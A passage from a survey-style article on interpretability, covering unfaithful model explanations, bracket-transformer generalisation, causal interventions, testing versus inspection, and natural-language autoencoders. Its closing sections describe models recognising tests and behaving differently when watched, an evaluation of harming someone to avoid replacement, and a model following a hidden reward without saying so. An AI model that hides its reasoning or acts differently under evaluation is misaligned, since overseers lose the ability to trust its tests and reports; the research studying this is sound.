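CHIVE found a clearer case. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of fourteen and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning, it gave the sensible justification that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

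### Whether explanations help people catch a biased model

Even a faithful explanation may not help a person who has to act on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each participant viewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations, which were heat maps laid over chest X-rays, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

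The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that participants diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly without help. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also showed participants deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not help participants recover the lost accuracy.

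The heat maps in the biased cases did contain the relevant information, because they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. But a participant had to notice this, work out that the bones indicated age, and realise that age was not a good enough reason to diagnose pneumonia. The people who rated dog-breed classifiers had similar difficulty using attribution maps to reject a faulty model.

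Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw attribution maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The study did not include a biased model, so it does not show whether the maps would have helped the surgeons reject bad predictions.

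### Why a true reason may not apply to the next case

An input can explain one decision but not another, even if the model treats it the same way both times. Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%. In the pneumonia model, asthma multiplies every patient's odds of death by 0.8. If a patient's risk would otherwise be 10.9%, asthma lowers it to 8.9%, and the patient goes home because of the asthma. If the risk would otherwise be 20%, asthma lowers it to 16.7%, and the hospital still admits the patient.

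In a neural network, the effect of one part of the input can also depend on the rest. Renaming either "max" or "min" removed most of Gemma's mistakes about `randomNum`. Once one has been renamed, the other has little effect, so "Gemma made the mistake because of the word *min*" would be true of the original script but nearly false of a version where "max" had been renamed "a".

A general principle in a model's explanation can hide what its decision depended on. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it had not applied the principle as a rule.

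*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Gemma avoided the mistake in 4 of 30 responses to the original script, so the parameter names made it likely but not certain. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who always knew the model's most likely answer could achieve a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

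Researchers therefore need to specify which cases an explanation covers and test it on other cases of that kind. In another CHIVE investigation, a model converting a user's code to the programming language MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The agent found the same behavior in other MATLAB requests but never with R or JavaScript, which supports a claim about MATLAB requests in general. The `randomNum` experiments all used one function, so they do not show how often Gemma misreads other functions with parameters called "max" and "min".

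## Predicting how a model will behave on new kinds of input

The explanation for one of a model's decisions may not apply to the next, especially when the next input is unlike anything in the training data. Predicting the model's behavior would be most useful for such inputs, because its score on held-out data measures performance only on familiar kinds of input. Some researchers therefore examine a model's internals on familiar data to try to predict what it will do on unfamiliar data.

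In the harder version of this problem, the researcher sees only activations from familiar inputs and must predict which rule the model will follow on new kinds of input. In an easier version, the researcher also sees the activations from the new input and must judge whether the model's answer is right.

### Brackets that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. They chose training strings for which two different rules would give the same labels.

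Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ brackets of a string, and let $n$ be the string's length. The counting rule accepts the string if

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule accepts it if, in addition,

$$o(j) \geq c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n,$$

which means that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The string `())(()` shows the difference.

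| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far, $o(j)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far, $c(j)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. By position 3, two brackets have closed but only one has opened, so the nesting rule rejects it.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so that, by design, either rule fit the training data. Every model classified at least 99% of held-out strings correctly. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. A model following the counting rule accepts all of these strings, and one following the nesting rule rejects them all.

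Sixty-six models accepted every new string. Only three rejected every one, though 28 rejected at least 90%. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, two-layer networks tended to learn it, and three-layer networks sometimes learned it and sometimes didn't. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data changed the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

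Eighteen one-layer models followed a third rule on the new strings, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All eighteen had trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused parts of a network. If the researchers are right, part of a network can have no visible effect on the held-out score and still determine the model's output on new inputs.

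### Attention patterns that predict the rule

A transformer contains attention heads, each of which computes weights that set how much it takes from each position in the input. These models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at the weight $a(j)$ that each head placed on bracket $j$ from there. They called a position a violation if closing brackets were ahead at that point. A head tracks violations in a string if there is some threshold $t$ for which one of these statements holds at every position:

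$$a(j) \geq t \iff o(j) < c(j) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(j) \geq t \iff o(j) \geq c(j).$$

In the example string, only position 3 is a violation. A head tracks violations if it puts most of its weight there, or if it spreads its weight over the other five positions and nearly ignores position 3. The researchers counted a head as a tracking head if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

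The counting rule can be applied without locating violations, so a model that tracks them has probably learned something about nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head rejected most of the new strings, which supports this guess. The absence of a tracking head was a less reliable sign, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had none.

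The researchers tested the forecasts by fitting predictors on some models and applying them to others. The table gives the AUC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule.

| Information used by the predictor | Models with familiar training settings | Models with an unfamiliar training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
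| Summary statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the predictor had been trained on other models with the same depth and weight decay, those settings were more useful for prediction than the model's attention patterns. For new combinations of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the attention patterns still helped. The column for new combinations is based on only six of them, because in the other three all the models had the same outcome.

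### What happened when the researchers disabled the heads

To test whether the tracking heads produce the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues ran an ablation that made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over the string.

The answer depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always puts more weight on the violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting the new strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the rule. But it made models with sign-matching heads better at rejecting them, so those heads interfered with the nesting rule even though their presence predicted it.

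Li and colleagues got the same results when they disabled heads one at a time and when they replaced each head's attention pattern with its average. They suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that the heads malfunction on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made them more common.

The researchers got this surprising result when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecaster has only the familiar strings, and when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on those, ablating heads of either type tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. The heads used for the forecasts may therefore have supported the nesting rule more than the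 surprising result suggests.

Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed behaviour on new strings a great deal. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues think the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but are less reliable on others. A component that can be disabled without changing the held-out score may therefore still have a large effect on new inputs.

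### The same approach with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. A model given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should produce a question that starts with "Does". It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and in the training data these were always the same word. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces a question that starts with "Doesn't".

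Here, a tracking head is an attention head that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins, in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine models had one, and 76% of them mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly used that rule on new sentences, 85% had a tracking head.

By those percentages, about 53 of the 79 models used the main-clause rule. A forecaster who always predicted that rule would be right 67% of the time, and one who predicted it only for models with the head would be right about 72% of the time. The rule appeared in roughly 45 of the 59 models with the head and 8 of the 20 without it, so knowing whether a model has the head improves prediction, but much less than it did for brackets. Disabling the heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average,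 so they had little effect on it.

### Locating a variable by swapping activations

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach. They worked on the easier version of the problem, with one large language model, and looked for parts of the network that could be shown to cause its answers.

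The main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies part of a network's activations from one input to another. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Anna and Ben were at the office, and Ben decided to give a book to". The correct answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. A researcher suspects that the model first determines whether the answer is the first or second name, and then looks up the name in that position.

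To test this, the researcher takes another sentence whose answer is the second name, such as one where Carla gives something to David. They copy the activations suspected of holding the position from the new sentence into the model's run on the original sentence. If these activations do hold the position, the model should now answer "Ben", the second name in the original sentence. If it still answers "Anna", the copied activations made no difference. If it answers "David", they contained the name itself.

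The copied part is usually a set of directions in the activations and not a set of whole neurons. If the rows of a matrix $Q$ are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the altered activations are

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} - Q^\top Q\, h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, h_{\text{source}}.$$

This replaces the original sentence's values along those directions with the other sentence's. An existing search method adjusts $Q$ to maximize the share of swaps that give the output the suspected procedure predicts. This share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

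### Two ways to predict whether an answer is right

Huang and colleagues reasoned that if a model answers familiar questions by computing a certain variable, its answer to an unfamiliar question is more trustworthy when it has computed the variable properly for that question too. They based two scores on this idea.

Counterfactual simulation takes the variable from the new input $x$ and copies it into $k$ familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. For familiar input $i$, let $y_i^*$ be the output that the suspected procedure predicts after the swap, and $\hat{y}_i$ the output that the model gives. In the version that compares final answers, the score is

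$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*\right].$$

If the position copied from a new sentence produces the predicted name in 18 of 20 familiar sentences, the score is 0.9. When the procedure's prediction depends on the model's answer to the new input, the score measures how clearly the model computed a value, so a model that clearly computed the wrong value could still score well.

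Value probing is cheaper. A linear probe, trained on familiar inputs, reads the variable from the located directions and gives each possible value $v$ a probability $p_v(x)$. The score is the probability of the likeliest value:

$$s(x) = \max_v\, p_v(x).$$

Probabilities of 0.95 for "first" and 0.05 for "second" give a score of 0.95. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a score of 0.55, which suggests that the model does not strongly favor either option.

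### Five tasks and ten changes of input

Huang and colleagues tested both scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They changed the input for each task in two ways that left the required procedure the same but lowered the model's accuracy.

| Task | Changes to the input |
|---|---|
| Give the name that appears only once | Chinese names; the sentence recast as a story with a question |
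| Say whether a price lies between two limits | A different currency sign; typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | A template in Japanese; example cities all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects | New labels for the options; an extra, false option |
| Follow an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Longer passages; a rephrased request |

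They compared the scores with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its own output, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Half of the answers in each test were right.

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods'. With Chinese names, the model's accuracy on the first task fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation still separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the best confidence score. Value probing was sometimes competitive but usually worse than the other methods that used causal features.

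In the city task, counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the inputs became harder. When both example cities were in Vietnam, the model got 89% of answers right, and the two methods did about equally well, with confidence scoring 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. When both cities were in Suriname, the model got 72% right, and confidence scored 0.739 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

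The researchers also compared a probe trained on activations from the last word of the prompt, a common choice, with the same kind of probe trained on activations from the place where they had located the causal variable. With Chinese names, the AUC was 0.607 for the last word and 0.806 for the causal variable. With the story version, it was 0.444 for the last word and 0.665 for the causal variable. Many places in the network contained signs of a right answer on familiar inputs, but only a few of those signs remained when the inputs changed, mostly in places the model used to produce its answers.

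The gain was small on MMLU. With the false option added, counterfactual simulation reached 0.810, compared with 0.770 for confidence. On the unchanged questions, confidence was slightly better. Huang and colleagues point out that questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format. They could therefore describe how the model picks a letter, but that has little to do with its knowledge of a subject such as law.

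As that example shows, the method requires someone to propose a procedure for the task, confirm by swapping activations that the model follows it, and collect familiar inputs that the model gets right. The new inputs must also require the same procedure. Huang and colleagues took their procedures from earlier research. Features that matched the procedure more closely in the swapping test usually gave better predictions, but some features in early layers passed the test and predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

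### Whether the evidence has to be causal

The two studies seem to conflict. In one, features that cause the model's answers were the most reliable guide to its behavior on new inputs. In the other, a feature could predict the rule while working against it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend the causal side in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use a standard distinction between three levels of causal claim and apply it to refusal:

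- An association means that activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request.
- An intervention shows that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
- A counterfactual claim concerns one case, such as a prompt that tricked the model into giving a harmful answer, and says that a certain change would have made it refuse that prompt.

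Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Even a successful intervention does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against a new kind of trick. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half implied more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

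Joshi and colleagues mainly argue that a finding carries over to new inputs only if the evidence rules out other explanations that fit the same data but would fail elsewhere. If positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones are always about restaurants, researchers can't determine from that data, with any method, whether a direction in the activations represents sentiment or topic. They can still predict that a probe for sentiment may fail on positive restaurant reviews, and they know to collect some of those and some negative film reviews. Joshi and colleagues give the same reply to people who would judge interpretability only by its success on practical test tasks. They argue that success on a test task is little evidence of success on the real one unless it rules out explanations that would work only on the test.

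Li and colleagues answer that prediction is a worthwhile goal in its own right. They compare their study to genetics, where researchers found a correlation between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Such a link can help a doctor before anyone knows the mechanism. Editing a gene to test the link can also disturb unrelated processes.

Both sides can be right, because finding a correlation takes many models whose behaviour on new inputs can be checked, and a developer often has only one large model. Researchers found the link between attention patterns and nesting by checking how many models behaved on new strings. The link weakened when the training settings changed, with the AUC falling from 0.85 to 0.73, as Joshi and colleagues would expect. A developer can run causal tests on a single model, but Huang and colleagues needed to know the procedure beforehand and had to wait for the new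 input.

Causal evidence can also be misleading. A common way to check a circuit, a small set of connected components said to produce some behaviour, is to replace all the signals outside it and see whether the output stays the same. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits produced by four automatic methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better standard score on this check did worse at reproducing the model's answers to new prompts of the same kind.

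Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replaced signals, which make the remaining components work under conditions that never occur in normal use. The choice of replacement can greatly affect the results. In a test on a year-comparison task, using circuits the researchers had made by editing a known one, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were signals from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings, although the researchers had selected those cases. If causal scores can mislead on familiar prompts, researchers have even more reason to check them on unfamiliar ones.

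### When the interpretation itself fails on new data

Predicting a model's behavior from its internals relies on those internals meaning the same thing on new inputs, which they often don't. Researchers found the refusal feature mentioned earlier in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. Joshi and colleagues list other cases, including probes that fail when the data change and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

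Such failures can happen even in very small networks. Heads that tracked violations on familiar bracket strings did so reliably on new ones only 77% of the time. A description of a head that was accurate on the training data could therefore be wrong on new inputs.

In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe how looking at a narrow range of text can give researchers an illusion of understanding. For example, it can make single neurons in BERT seem to stand for simple ideas. They propose treating an interpretation as a scientific hypothesis, which should predict when the model will fail and how it will behave on inputs where the supposed mechanism still applies but rival shortcuts stop working. Such inputs are much like the targeted test sets that developers use to check a suspected rule.

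Some researchers would like others to study how a mechanism develops during training and whether it appears in other models, instead of describing one finished network. In image classifiers, for example, neurons that respond to only one class seemed promising for understanding the network. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and then that they were remnants of early training. Researchers have also found that the same broad mechanism can persist through training while the neurons that carry it out keep changing. So a forecast based on a particular neuron is less likely to remain accurate than one based on the broader mechanism.

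Biderman and colleagues cite the bracket study as a good example of this approach because it used hundreds of models. They also describe an experiment in which researchers changed the point in training at which a language model developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that a jump in its grammatical ability followed. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation between finished models, but it requires control over training, which an outside auditor of a commercial model would not have.

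### How far the small examples reach

The bracket models had at most 153,000 parameters, about one fifty-thousandth as many as the Llama model. Li and colleagues warn that single attention heads matter less in larger networks, which makes patterns like these harder to find. More importantly, they knew both candidate rules before they looked for a sign of either. A developer whose model might be using surgical ink or the edge of an X-ray usually doesn't know the candidate rules in advance. A third rule can turn up even in a task designed to have two, as it did in the eighteen models that judged strings by their first bracket.

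The Llama study is closer to ordinary use because it uses a real model and some of the tasks are only partly understood. But the researchers chose the new inputs so that the model's procedure stayed the same, and they tested the changed inputs on only one model. The results are good evidence that a known mechanism can help flag wrong answers after a moderate change in the input, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the model switches to a procedure nobody has described for a new kind of problem.

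### A competition on olympiad mathematics

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition meant to test such forecasts on stronger models and harder problems. It is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for mathematical AI systems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. They may use the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems, and the organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

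The organisers first tried two methods on a small sample from one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the activations was right 58.37% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69.23% of the time. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, by one team of entrants (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), found that the probe's small advantage over guessing came partly from choosing the best layer after seeing the results. When the team chose the layer without looking at the test cases, accuracy was 55.2%.

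The challenge labels an answer robust if no type of alteration lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if any type lowers it by at least 25. Ishraq and colleagues also noticed that the labels agreed in all 20 pairs where two of the smaller models had labels for the same problem. On its website for the challenge, the Fields Model Initiative had asked entrants to tell which model really understood a problem, but in these data the label depended on the problem and hardly at all on the model.

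The team therefore tried to predict each problem's difficulty. They trained probes on 497 other problems to estimate how long a reference model would reason about a problem, based on a model's activations as it read that problem. They then predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. Training the probes required no robustness labels.

On the organisers' hidden validation cases, the method got 10 of 14 right for small models, while a baseline that gave the same answer to every case for a given model got 9. With a larger model included, the method got 14 of 21 right and the baseline got 12. These scores are not fully independent, because the team had used earlier submissions to work out how many of the hidden cases were robust for each model and had set its thresholds to match. On 34 public cases, the method got 28 right and a rule based only on the length of the problem got 24,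 but the team had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust.

The difficulty probe gives some support to both sides of the dispute over causal evidence. When the researchers pushed one model's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's later readings changed but the length of the model's reasoning did not. So a feature with no demonstrated causal role helped with prediction, as in the bracket study. But when they applied the same rule to a different collection of mathematics problems, where easier problems were less likely to get robust answers, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

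The likely cause was that different alterations made the models fail. In the olympiad problems, it was most often an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, which the models often failed to notice. In the other collection, it was usually a rewrite that moved the problem to a different setting, and the easier problems had more of these rewrites. The probe measured difficulty in both collections, but difficulty was related to robustness in opposite ways.

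Another of the team's methods that looked promising used how predictable a problem's wording was to the model. It reached an AUC of 0.867 on the data the team had, but then got 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. The team estimated that it would have needed between 63 and 320 labelled cases to detect the effects it saw, and it had between 33 and 61.

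## Whether looking inside adds anything to testing behaviour

Reading a model's weights or activations takes far more work than running the model and checking its answers, so it is worth doing only if it reveals something that good tests would miss. Sometimes it doesn't, as in the CHIVE experiments, where tools that read activations did not help to predict how edits would change a model's behaviour. Some authors think testing is enough in general, and the precedent they cite most often is medicine.

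### The case for testing alone

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that hospitals should judge machine-learning models in the same way. The reasoning, which Grote (2023) sets out in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that people in both fields can build powerful tools before they understand the causes involved, and that explanations based on incomplete knowledge are often misleading. A randomised trial doesn't need an explanation of how the treatment works. It assigns treatment at random, so the groups should not differ systematically in age or severity of illness, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect.

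Grote agrees with London that a trial should measure patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Such a trial could in principle have exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, since asthmatics sent home would have fared badly. But it would have exposed the rule by harming those patients, which reading the rule avoided. If the trial included few asthmatics, the average result might still have looked good.

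Grote mainly objects that trial results carry over less well for models than for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work for similar patients in another, but a model may fail at a second hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Grote also worries that doctors who don't know what a model relies on can't tell when to overrule it.

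The Thai example is a good argument against relying on a single trial, but not against testing, because a short trial at that hospital would have revealed the problem. Studying the weights beforehand might have shown that the network was sensitive to lighting, but not that the hospital was dark. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, though he still prefers models with some interpretability built in.

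Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a more general argument. To trust a model, a person must first specify a contract, which says what inputs the model will face, what tasks it should do and what counts as success. The question is then how likely the model is to fulfil the contract, given the evidence:

$$P\big(S(f, T, P_c) = 1 \mid B\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T$ is the set of tasks, $P_c$ is the distribution of inputs in the contract, and $S$ is 1 if the model succeeds. $B$ is everything known about the model's behaviour. Anyone who can run the model on any input can collect this evidence, so Shen concludes that nobody strictly needs to look inside the model. He defines bugs as undesirable input-output behaviour, which a developer can find by running the model. He adds that inspection alone is rarely enough, since programmers may trust a short program after reading it but will test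 a long one.

Shen's conclusion follows from his definitions, but he admits that collecting enough evidence can take enormous effort. This is easiest when the tester has plenty of examples of the inputs the contract covers. Without them, the tester has to infer how the model will behave from how it behaves on other inputs. Shen thinks interpretability can help with this, particularly in showing that a model will fail. If a developer learns that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, they can predict mistakes on pictures of sauce without spoons before collecting any. The same knowledge can also do harm, and Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on transparent models than on opaque ones even when the transparent models performed worse.

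### What tests can miss

The simplest argument for looking inside a model is that nobody can test every input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ twenty-word sequences, and a run of successful tests puts an upper bound on the likely failure rate only for inputs like the ones tested.

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could itself be a form of evaluation, because two models can behave identically in tests while one uses a sound method and the other a fragile shortcut. They say this matters when a developer knows about a fault and wants to find its cause, sees good answers but suspects the method behind them, or wants to find faults that nobody has thought of. Behavioural tests are less useful in each successive case, because a tester has to know what to test for.

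Someone who agrees with Shen could reply that if two models give the same output on every input, the difference between their methods has no practical effect. If their outputs differ on some input, a test with that input will show it. The dispute is then mostly about how to find such an input. For the bracket models, a thousand well-chosen strings were enough to distinguish the counting rule from the nesting rule, but the researchers could choose them only because they already had both rules in mind.

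This reply does not hold for some legal requirements. Lee and colleagues point out that some regulations forbid using protected characteristics in certain decisions. A lender might then have to show how its model reached a decision, even if the decision was reasonable.

Testing is also harder if a model can distinguish tests from real use. Shen treats a model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. This is still true of a model that recognises tests, but the model may detect a difference between test inputs and real ones, and its behaviour can depend on that difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 tests will produce about 3 failures instead of 30. If it recognises all of them, they will produce none, and running more tests of the same kind won't help.

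### Putting activations into words

Developers usually learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a way to look for suspicions that a model does not write down. The researchers train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

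If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. To grade an autoencoder, the researchers compare that error with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error from guessing the average activation every time:

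$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}.$$

Guessing the average therefore scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some drifted into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

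The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model and might add plausible inferences of its own.

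Editing the descriptions is a partial check. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the usual rhyme, but only about half the attempts worked, and some of the lines were odd.

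A second experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference to the model, it became much more likely to give an odd number. The edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

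The method has also helped find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then suspected, and found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. A search for examples with the prompt and answer in different languages would also have found them, but only if someone had thought to run it.

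### Signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested in 16 evaluations. Seven tested its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and nine tested its abilities. For each transcript, the researchers used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random points in Opus 4.6's responses, and another model graded whether each description referred to a test. They counted Opus 4.6 as aware of the test in that transcript if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97% of them.

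By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the sixteen evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in what it wrote. Written awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, which tests whether the model would harm someone to avoid being replaced.

Counting a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions refers to a test makes false alarms more likely. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on real coding sessions and flagged 2 of 50, or 4%, both understandably, because people were discussing how to design evaluations. But 50 sessions is a small sample, and the true rate of false alarms could be well above 5%, so evaluations that only just passed the threshold are weak evidence.

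Since nobody can observe what a model believes, the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and looked for a matching change in the measure. They did this in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use, where the measure was generally lower.
- They added a direction to the activations that represents being tested, or subtracted it. The measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried at one fixed strength.
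- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The rewritten prompts are probably the best evidence, because they changed only the model's input. If researchers add a direction for "being tested" to the activations and then find it in descriptions of those activations, they mainly show that the verbaliser can detect that direction.

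The measure can also miss awareness. On the evaluation where the model often wrote that it suspected a test, the autoencoder found less awareness than the model's text showed. Random sampling usually missed the few sentences where the model stated its suspicion, but even the autoencoder's descriptions of words near those sentences did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations rather than to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

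A model may also recognise a test and still behave as it usually does. Some of the flagged descriptions only named a well-known coding benchmark, which doesn't show that the model solved the problem differently. To show that awareness makes a test misleading, researchers would have to change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes too.

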